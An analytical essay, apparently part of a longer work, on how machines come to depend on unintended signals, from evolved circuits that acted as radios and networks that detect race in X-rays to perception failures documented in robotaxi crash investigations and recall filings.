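*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without them. He gave a search program ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and let it connect them in any way the switches allowed.

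Each circuit received the score

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, and k a constant. The values f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings spread over 2 milliseconds, so their ratio rewards a steady output. The last factor is largest when f hits the target. Below about 60 Hz a circuit scored only a, because Layzell wanted to rule out the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. He rewarded a strong output even if it was mere noise, since random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate and the search needed something to build on.

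Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and that the waves stayed steady long enough to earn a good score. The 60 Hz limit had excluded the stray signal that Layzell expected, but not these radio waves.

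A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input through which almost no current leaks away. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. When a person's hand came close to many of these circuits, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched earth, which confirmed the high resistance.

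The hand's effect shows that the circuits responded to nearby electric charge, but it doesn't show that the fluctuating signal came from the computers. Bird and Layzell introduce that explanation with "It seems", and they report no trial with the nearby computers switched off or the board inside a metal shield. The explanation is plausible, but a trial with a shield would have tested it far better than the hand did.

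Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced this result. A programmer has to specify how each feature of the simulated world affects each component, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the computation manageable. A simulated laboratory would have contained no radio waves from computers unless the programmer had already thought that they mattered, so the search could not have made use of them. They conclude that a device can acquire a new sense only if it operates in the physical world and is made of parts that have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus.

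Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier example of a device developing its own sensor. In 1958 Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of ferrous sulphate solution in which iron threads grew between electrodes wherever the current was strongest. He supplied more current whenever the dish behaved as he wanted, and within about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Pask chose sound as the stimulus, though, while Layzell's circuits came to use radio waves without anyone planning it.

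The argument is convincing about discovery, and it applies to robots too. A robot trained entirely in a simulator cannot learn to rely on signals that the simulator lacks, even if they reach its sensors later. But a simulation can still help to confirm a signal once somebody suspects it, as another of Layzell's circuits shows.

### Removing the suspected source

Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, had earlier evolved a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high. After 2,500 rounds, the circuit worked almost perfectly, although it had no direct connection to the 0-volt line it needed. It was connected through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output, and it stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell add that the circuit also worked in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a plain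 resistor, which showed that the oscilloscope's resistance was enough to make the circuit work.

Investigators can test a suspected signal by removing or blocking its source, but the result can mislead them. Some evolved oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. But when Layzell loaded the same design onto the board again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off, and failed only if he set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that a tiny jolt in the power supply could destroy. A removal test therefore needs a fresh start with the source already absent, because removing the source can itself cause the failure.

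*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson restricted the search to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary, and the circuit had no clock or external parts to measure the longer intervals. After about 4,100 rounds of evolution, it worked without visible faults.

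To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and discarded every cell that had no route to the output, which left about half. He then ran a program that picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, measured the circuit's performance again, and left the cell frozen if performance had not dropped. The program repeated this until it could freeze no more cells.

Only 32 cells mattered, including some that had no route to the output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, but freezing that cell severely damaged performance. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. Anyone relying on the wiring diagram would have dismissed these cells as idle, even though the diagram was accurate.

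The automatic test would also have missed some of the cells that mattered. In one corner of the circuit, freezing any single cell reduced the score too little for the program to notice, so it left the cell frozen and moved on to the next. Once all of these cells were frozen, the circuit performed clearly worse. Thompson had to intervene, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch occasional errors. Removing possible influences one at a time can miss a group that are individually weak but matter together.

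Thompson also warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit had evolved at 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, its output began to flicker for one of the two tones. Temperature affected the circuit, but only as a disturbance. To show that a machine gets useful information from a signal, an investigator has to find that the machine does its task worse without the signal.

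These cases show that a machine can depend on signals its makers never considered, but not how common this is. Circuits that work as their designers intended are rarely written up, so the published cases overrepresent surprising results. Even within his own experiment, Layzell reports only that "some" circuits behaved like radios, without a count. He and Thompson had also deliberately dropped the usual restrictions of electronic design, such as a common clock, to see what the search would produce. Commercial robots, by contrast, have shielded cables, filtered power, and sensors that deliver data through fixed channels. Estimating how often robots rely on unnoticed signals would require running the same removal tests on a representative sample of robots and publishing all the results, including the unsurprising ones.

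### Race in medical images

The most closely tested case of an unnoticed signal comes from medical imaging. It is relevant to robots because the machine is a trained network like those that process a robot's camera images, and the signal arrives through the intended sensor instead of leaking in through a circuit board.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. They treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score for, say, "Black" to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient from the other groups. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

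Networks predicted patients' race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on images from the hospital system that supplied the training data, and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals. They also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96 for a whole scan) and mammograms (0.81). Gichoya and colleagues say radiologists widely believe they can't identify a patient's race from such images, but the study did not test radiologists on this.

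The researchers then tested whether the network was inferring race from possible differences between Black and White patients, such as build. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and diagnoses with 0.61 at best. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. These checks rule out the obvious substitutes as a full explanation. However, when the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, and the paper's main text doesn't discuss the drop. Disease may matter more than the other checks suggest, or balancing the data may only have left fewer images for training.

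Next they degraded the images in ways that should have destroyed the signal if it lay in any one place.

| What the network received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Full chest X-ray | 0.98 |
| Brightest pixels, such as bone, clipped | 0.96 |
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or more | Above 0.95 |
| Added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Regions that seemed most influential covered | At least 0.67 |

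The researchers also filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on only broad shapes did well until the blur became severe. Networks trained on only fine texture still did well on images that the team's radiologists could no longer recognize as X-rays. The researchers also divided each image into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image.

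The success of a network trained on filtered images shows that the information is present in what remains of the image. It doesn't show that the original network used all of these cues, because the new network can learn cues that the original ignored. The X-ray appears to register something associated with race in many ways. If so, covering one region reveals little about whether a network relied on it, because another region can take its place.

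### Whether the scanner settings explain it

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cue their models used to predict race, and they doubted that it came from how hospitals take X-rays. The models still performed well on images from a single machine and a single hospital, and in two of the datasets all patients had been imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

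Lotter (2024) challenged that presumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), he showed that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute substantially to the recognition of race. Staff usually X-ray patients from behind if they can stand, and from the front with a portable machine if they are confined to bed. If one racial group is X-rayed in bed more often than others, the view carries information about race even when everyone visits the same hospital. Lotter also reports that correcting for such settings made diagnostic networks less likely to miss disease in some groups.

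Sutariya and Petersen cite another result that fits an explanation in terms of settings. Burns and colleagues found that race can be predicted from just the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without any information about shape. Exposure and image processing affect those counts, but tissue does too, so the result doesn't settle whether settings are the explanation.

*RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ, goes further and attributes the networks' success largely to non-biological confounders, meaning circumstances that happen to vary with race. Such descriptions are a good way to find possible causes, but to confirm one, an investigator would have to equalize the setting across groups and find that the prediction fails. Lotter's work makes it likely that settings carry part of the signal, but other cues may also contribute, particularly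 since the networks did well at unfamiliar hospitals with their own machines and habits.

The answer may also differ between types of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution, but they predicted race less well, and that performance did not carry over between institutions. The paper's experiments suggest that the networks were guessing race from known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity without images, from the values of vital signs alone.

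### Whether a diagnostic network uses race

Training a network to predict race favors any cue that helps, but the networks doctors use are trained to detect disease and might not encode such cues. In *Reading Race*, an early version of the Gichoya study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced only its final layer with one that predicted race. The AUC was 0.86, so the disease network had encoded race, or something closely associated with it, even though it had not been trained to do so.

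Sutariya and Petersen did a similar test under stricter conditions and got a much lower figure, 0.64. They used only frontal views and one image per patient, varied the training images at random, and tested on a set that balanced disease across four racial and ethnic groups. Several of these steps remove possible cues, which may explain the difference from 0.86, but too many things changed at once to tell which mattered.

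Sutariya and Petersen then tried removing more of the image. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC from 0.62 to 0.57 on images from another hospital, but it also lowered diagnostic accuracy from 0.74 to 0.70. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the race AUC to 0.59 and left diagnostic accuracy nearly unchanged, so they recommend cropping. However, neither method made a clear difference on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. Cropping is therefore a promising precaution, but it does not delete the signal.

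A network that encodes a patient's race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested encoding and use separately in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, with 230,697 images from 60,518 patients. They took the internal numbers that a frozen network produced for each X-ray and tested whether a simple model could recover the patient's race from them. Then they subtracted the part of those numbers that varied linearly with race, retrained a simple classifier for ten findings such as pneumonia, and measured how much accuracy it lost.

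Across six networks, the simple model distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but subtracting that information reduced the accuracy of the findings by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover (0.77), yet subtracting it reduced accuracy by 0.018, twelve times as much. How easily an investigator can recover information from a network is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's output depends on it.

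Kim and colleagues point out that the subtraction was incomplete. A more flexible model could still recover race from the remaining numbers with an AUC of 0.91. When they used a method that also removes more complex patterns, race and sex still mattered least of the five characteristics they tested, at about a fifth of the figure for heart failure. Because they retrained the classifier each time, it could also have switched to other cues. Their result is good evidence that these classifiers don't need race to perform well, but weaker evidence about what a particular hospital's software does.

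The study by Kim and colleagues counts against a claim at the end of Gichoya and colleagues' article, that networks "appear to make use of this capability [recognizing a patient's race]" to produce different outcomes for different groups. Diagnostic accuracy differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, more than 30 times the effect of subtracting race. The gap followed differences in how common each finding was in each group. Unequal accuracy is a problem for patients, but by itself it is not evidence that the network recognizes their race and acts on it.

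### Body pose from radio waves

Through-wall sensing starts with a signal that physicists understand well but people can't read, whereas in the cases above, investigators looked for a signal after a machine had unexpectedly succeeded. Radio waves at roughly Wi-Fi frequencies pass through many interior walls and bounce off human bodies, so the echoes contain information about a person in the next room. At a wavelength of about 5 cm, skin and clothing are smooth enough to reflect the waves somewhat like a mirror. An arm at the wrong angle reflects them away from the receiver and briefly vanishes from the echoes.

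A network could learn to reconstruct a body from such fragments if it had enough labeled examples. People can label a photograph by clicking on each elbow and knee, but nobody can do this for a radio echo. Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, solved the problem by recording the same scenes with a camera and a radio at the same time. An existing vision network located the joints in the video, and those positions became the labels for the matching echoes. After training, the radio network worked without the camera. It was almost as accurate as the vision network in scenes visible to a camera, and it could also estimate the poses of people behind walls, although none of its training examples included a wall.

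This arrangement makes the system hard to check where no camera can see. Researchers can put a second camera on the far side of a test wall and compare its images with the system's output, but the result applies only to that wall and that room. A different wall may contain metal pipes or foil-backed insulation, which reflect radio waves, and a rescuer looking for someone behind a collapsed partition can't install a camera there first.

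The rescuer also cannot judge the output by how lifelike it looks, because a network that has only ever produced human figures can turn a misleading echo into a convincing human figure. Removal tests are more informative. Researchers can ask the person to leave the hidden room and see whether the figure disappears, or hang radio-absorbing material in front of one arm and see whether the output for that arm becomes uncertain. They can also have the person hold a pose agreed in advance, so that they know the correct answer without a camera.

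Even where a camera is available, its agreement with the radio network is not independent evidence, because the camera also supplied the training labels. If the vision network regularly places a seated person's hips too high, the radio network learns to do the same, and the shared error is scored as a success when the two are compared. To catch such errors, people have to label some of the test images by hand. The camera labels also limit what the radio network learns to report. The echoes may contain the rise and fall of a sleeping person's chest, but a network trained only on joint positions is not trained to report breathing.

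## What crash investigations and recalls show vehicles failing to perceive

After a crash, investigators can often obtain the car's logs, which record how its software interpreted the sensor readings from moment to moment. Few drivers who form theories about what their cars perceive ever get these logs. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls. A company that recalls a vehicle must file a description of the defect with NHTSA. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company often installs before filing.

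A log of this kind typically lists each object that the software detected, with a label and a predicted path. An entry proves that the software encoded something at that position. The network may also have held information that never reached the log, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the software encoded nothing there.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Investigators used a playback of the sensor data, provided by Uber, to build the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

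The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's previously detected positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle in a lane was to continue along that lane. The software gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

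Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead and the SUV was travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
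| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software couldn't calculate speed from a single position, so each time it changed her label, it treated her as stationary again. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it also assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Keeping her earlier positions might therefore not have been enough to correct the prediction. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed and could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

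The NTSB writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not allow for jaywalking. Its description of the software supports this explanation for the predicted path but not for the label. The software had a "pedestrian" label, and nothing in the description restricts it to crosswalks. The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks, but it might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. The NTSB does not explain why the lidar software labelled her a vehicle and then a bicycle. The bicycle at her side is an obvious possible cause, but the report describes no test of the same software on a person without one.

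The sensors detected the woman, and the software encoded an object at her position, but the log has no record of it encoding a person walking across the road. The published timeline gives only the highest-scoring label at each moment. If "pedestrian" scored almost as high, the network held more information about her than the timeline shows.

The SUV had slowed from 44.8 to 43.8 mph by 1.5 seconds before impact, but according to the logged plan, it was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection. Its speed alone would have misleadingly suggested that it was already reacting to the pedestrian it had detected. The software first took her into account 1.5 seconds before impact, when it planned to steer around her to the right. Steering around her was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

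The SUV's next actions had little to do with perception. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. If it still could not avoid a crash within Uber's braking limit, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. When the delay began, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, and a simple calculation from that figure gives a stopping distance of about 21 m. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the SUV might still have hit her, but at far less than the actual 39 mph.

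Video from the car's forward cameras shows the pedestrian only in the last two seconds, but a person could probably have seen her sooner. Four days after the crash, police repeated the scene under the same lighting. An officer driving the same SUV could see another officer, who wore dark clothes and held a bicycle, from 194 m before the impact site, almost ten seconds away at 45 mph. The driver was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but NTSB investigators also judged the street lighting sufficient and found a clear line of sight. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and traced the contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

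Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the SUV, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, however, so it tested how the system would brake for a pedestrian it had recognized, not whether it would have recognized a woman with a bicycle in the dark.

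### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco stepped into a crosswalk against the signal as two cars approached side by side. She crossed the lane of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and stopped in front of a human-driven Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on about 6 m with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

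Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs these seconds from two documents that Cruise commissioned, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis. The Cruise car's software started tracking the woman 38 seconds before the car hit her. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. This was enough information for a warning, but the software did not account for possible collisions between other road users.

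The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in view of the Cruise car's camera. At 2.0 seconds before the second impact, the Cruise software dropped her track, the record that links detections of one object from moment to moment. It still classified her as a pedestrian off and on until 0.3 seconds before impact. She entered the car's lane at 0.78 seconds, 6.6 m ahead, and immediate braking would have avoided her completely. The car sent its first braking command about half a second later, which was too late. It was responding to "occupied space" in its way, which shows that software can respond to an obstacle without a stable label for it.

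The subsystem that diagnosed the collision relied on where the software had tracked objects just before contact. By then the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar, and the software had lost track of her. The subsystem got her position wrong and diagnosed a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her first. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was designed to stay where it was after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others, depending partly on which part of the car had been hit. Because it had diagnosed a side impact, it set off to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, the engineering consultancy that wrote the technical analysis, also found that the car was wrong about its own location.

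The wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, clearly enough for a person to recognize them. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them, so the car had no lasting record of an object to stop for.

Her body eventually affected what the car did, through a different sensor. Her body resisted the car's motion, and 3.8 seconds after impact the left front wheel began to spin. The software treated this as a fault in the car's ability to move accurately and brought it to a halt at 8.8 seconds. Without the halt, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m. Nothing in the published account suggests that it connected the spinning wheel with a person. Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

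Cruise had already suspended its driverless service when it recalled 950 units of its software. It stated that with the update, the car would have remained stationary after the collision, but it did not claim that the new software would have recognized the legs.

Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith (2024) observes that the law firm Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. The admissions about the legs and the false side impact are more credible, since Cruise had nothing to gain by inventing them. Statements that favour the company need more caution. For example, Cruise told NHTSA that the Nissan had thrown the woman onto the ground in front of its car, but its remote assistance staff, watching the video, saw her on the bonnet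 at first. A body lying on the road is harder to detect than one at bonnet height, so Cruise's description makes the failure look more excusable.

### Recall filings from 2024 to 2026

The recall filings since then are much shorter, usually a few pages. Companies often leave the field for the cause blank, and if they say where the fault was, they do so in a sentence or two.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision. The pole stood inside the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had given it a low "damage score". It lay on the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that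 the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the car had detected the pole but classed it as harmless to hit, as it might a plastic bag. The fourth condition means that the car could pass such a pole safely because of a bin beside it. An observer would then think the car had avoided the pole itself. Similarly, a car can stop for the posts at either end of a chain without detecting the chain. By 6 June 2024, Waymo had updated both the software and the map on every affected car, so we can't tell from the filing whether a better damage score alone would have prevented the crash.

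The next recall concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which Waymo's cars had hit 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024 without injuring anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them. This leaves open whether the cars failed to perceive the barriers, and the answer may differ between collisions. Gaps between lidar beams might explain why a car missed a chain, but they are less likely to explain why it hit a solid gate. Waymo updated all 1,212 vehicles between 7 November and 26 December 2024 and claims that this made such collisions much less likely. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December, before the update had reached the whole fleet, and the filing doesn't include that car's software version.

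On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". If this account is right, the car registered and encoded the flood and changed its behavior in response, but not enough. The word "potentially" matters because neither a person nor a camera can tell how deep muddy water is from its surface. A cautious driver stops because the depth is unknown, but the car lacked this response on faster roads. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of such floods, but it was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May 2026.

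Two sets of incidents led to the recall over freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the signs. It writes that the Bay Area cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

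The cars drove between two cones without hitting either, which suggests that they had detected the cones as objects. The software may have failed to encode that a row of cones means the lane is closed. It may equally have encoded the closure but given another hazard higher priority. Waymo's remedy addresses both possibilities by improving recognition and changing the priorities, and it also makes the car slow down when it may be in a construction zone. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, and by 29 June 2026 Waymo had installed the remedy on all vehicles capable of driverless operation.

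Smoke can hide the road and also be the hazard. On 20 June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke from a fire in a traffic lane that nobody had yet closed with cones. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* reports that the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with a remote worker guiding it. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles for an update that "enhances existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke", and says it knows of no other such incident.

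The hard braking shows that the car reacted to something. It may have detected the smoke late, detected it early without treating it as a reason to slow down, or mistaken it for a solid object at the last moment, since smoke scatters lidar pulses back to the sensor. The published account doesn't establish which. In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the industry about emergency scenes and called the inability "to detect and appropriately respond" to them a functional insufficiency. It makes sense for a regulator to treat detection and response together, because a failure of either can put the car in firefighters' way.

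### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has swung out its stop arm. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near the children getting off and drove along its whole left side past the extended stop arm. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars.

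Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the fault to a stage after perception. A feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus could register as being in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this behaviour. It finished correcting the software on all the cars on 17 November 2025, so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over waiting.

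The explanation is plausible, and it is supported by the cars having slowed or stopped first. But a car might also stop for a large vehicle in the road or for children nearby, so stopping does not prove that it recognized the bus's signals. To find the fault, investigators would need the car's moment-by-moment estimate of whether the red lights were flashing and the arm was out. If the estimate stayed at "yes" while the car drove off, the fault lay in the decision, but if it switched to "no", perception had failed. Waymo's filing does not include this record.

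The correction did not end the violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's count had risen to 24 by January 2026, although Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December. The cause of a violation can be hard to locate, as one of these incidents, on 12 January 2026, shows. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that had its lights on and its arms out. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

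The worker made the immediate mistake. The question implies that the car had encoded at least the possibility of a school bus with active signals, but the software's reading of the lights may have been uncertain, or the question may have been a routine check of something already recognized. The NTSB has not reported what images the worker saw. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, three of them before the car sent its question, so illegal passing alone does not show that a driver failed to see the signals.

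In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had completed the correction, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The query is not a finding that the correction failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as intending to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", which suggests that the regulator does not consider the cause settled.

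Most incidents came after the correction, but that may be partly because the period after it was much longer. The correction ended about 13 weeks after the faulty software was released, and the query came almost a year later. Even if weekly incidents had halved, most would still fall in the longer period. This doesn't account for school holidays or a changing fleet. The total number of incidents might help to show whether the weekly rate fell, but NHTSA marks it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that describes the query document.

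### Where the failures occurred

The table lists the eight cases. Tempe is the only one where anyone tested what a person could see at the scene. The other entries in the second column are reasonable assumptions about an attentive driver.

| Case | What a person would see | What the system recorded, where published | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | A woman pushing a bicycle across the road | An object labelled vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Encoding, then a braking rule |
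| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | A woman hit by the next car, then her legs beside their own | An intermittent pedestrian, occupied space, a side impact, a brief detection of legs | Use before the impact, encoding around and after it |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | A wooden pole | An object with a low damage score | Encoding of the harm it could do |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2022–2024 | A closed entrance | Not published | Left open |
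| Waymo, school buses, 2025–2026 | Flashing red lights and a stop arm | That the car might be in the bus's way | Use, according to Waymo, with the later incidents unexplained |
| Waymo, flooded lane, 2026 | Water of unknown depth | Water that might be impassable | Use |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | Closure signs and cones | Not published | Encoding, use or both |
| Zoox, smoke, 2026 | Smoke and a fire | Not published | Left open |

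None of these cases shows that every sensor on a car missed the object. In the two best-documented crashes, the cars had registered the person and lost or misread her in later processing. Sensors may miss objects more often than these cases suggest, though, because failures in later processing are easier to find. An object that a car never registered leaves no entry in the list of detections, so investigators would have to search the raw readings and find no trace of it. The cause may then stay unknown, or the filing may describe it with a phrase that covers several possibilities.

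Logs also contain only the quantities that engineers decided to record. We know about the pole's damage score because Waymo's software computes one. If the software has no value for "this row of cones closes the lane", the log can't show whether the network distinguished such a row from scattered cones, and an investigator would have to examine the network itself. Outsiders can seldom check the labels that a log does contain. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB found that Uber's data on the SUV's motion agreed with recordings from Volvo's own control modules. Those modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so the NTSB relied on data that Uber supplied for the labels.

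School buses are a partial exception. Austin's buses have their own cameras (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), so the district can count violations without relying on Waymo. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. If any happened before the 20 August software release, Waymo's explanation cannot account for them. But the cameras show only what the car did, so the footage can rule out an explanation without revealing the actual cause.

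### Failures without a rate

The size of a recall is a poor guide to how often a failure happens. The flood recall covers 3,791 vehicles, but Waymo describes a single event. Its recalls have grown from 672 to 3,871 vehicles because the fleet has grown and cars of the same generation run much the same software. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many poles, floods and buses the cars passed without trouble, which the filings don't include.

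The rate of school bus violations is hard to estimate, even roughly. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means at least 2,000, the cars had at least 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or fewer than one citation per thousand encounters. But the number of encounters came from the company, which didn't define them. If most were buses driving along normally, the rate for buses with their stop arms out could be many times higher. The citations also exclude violations that nobody reported. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

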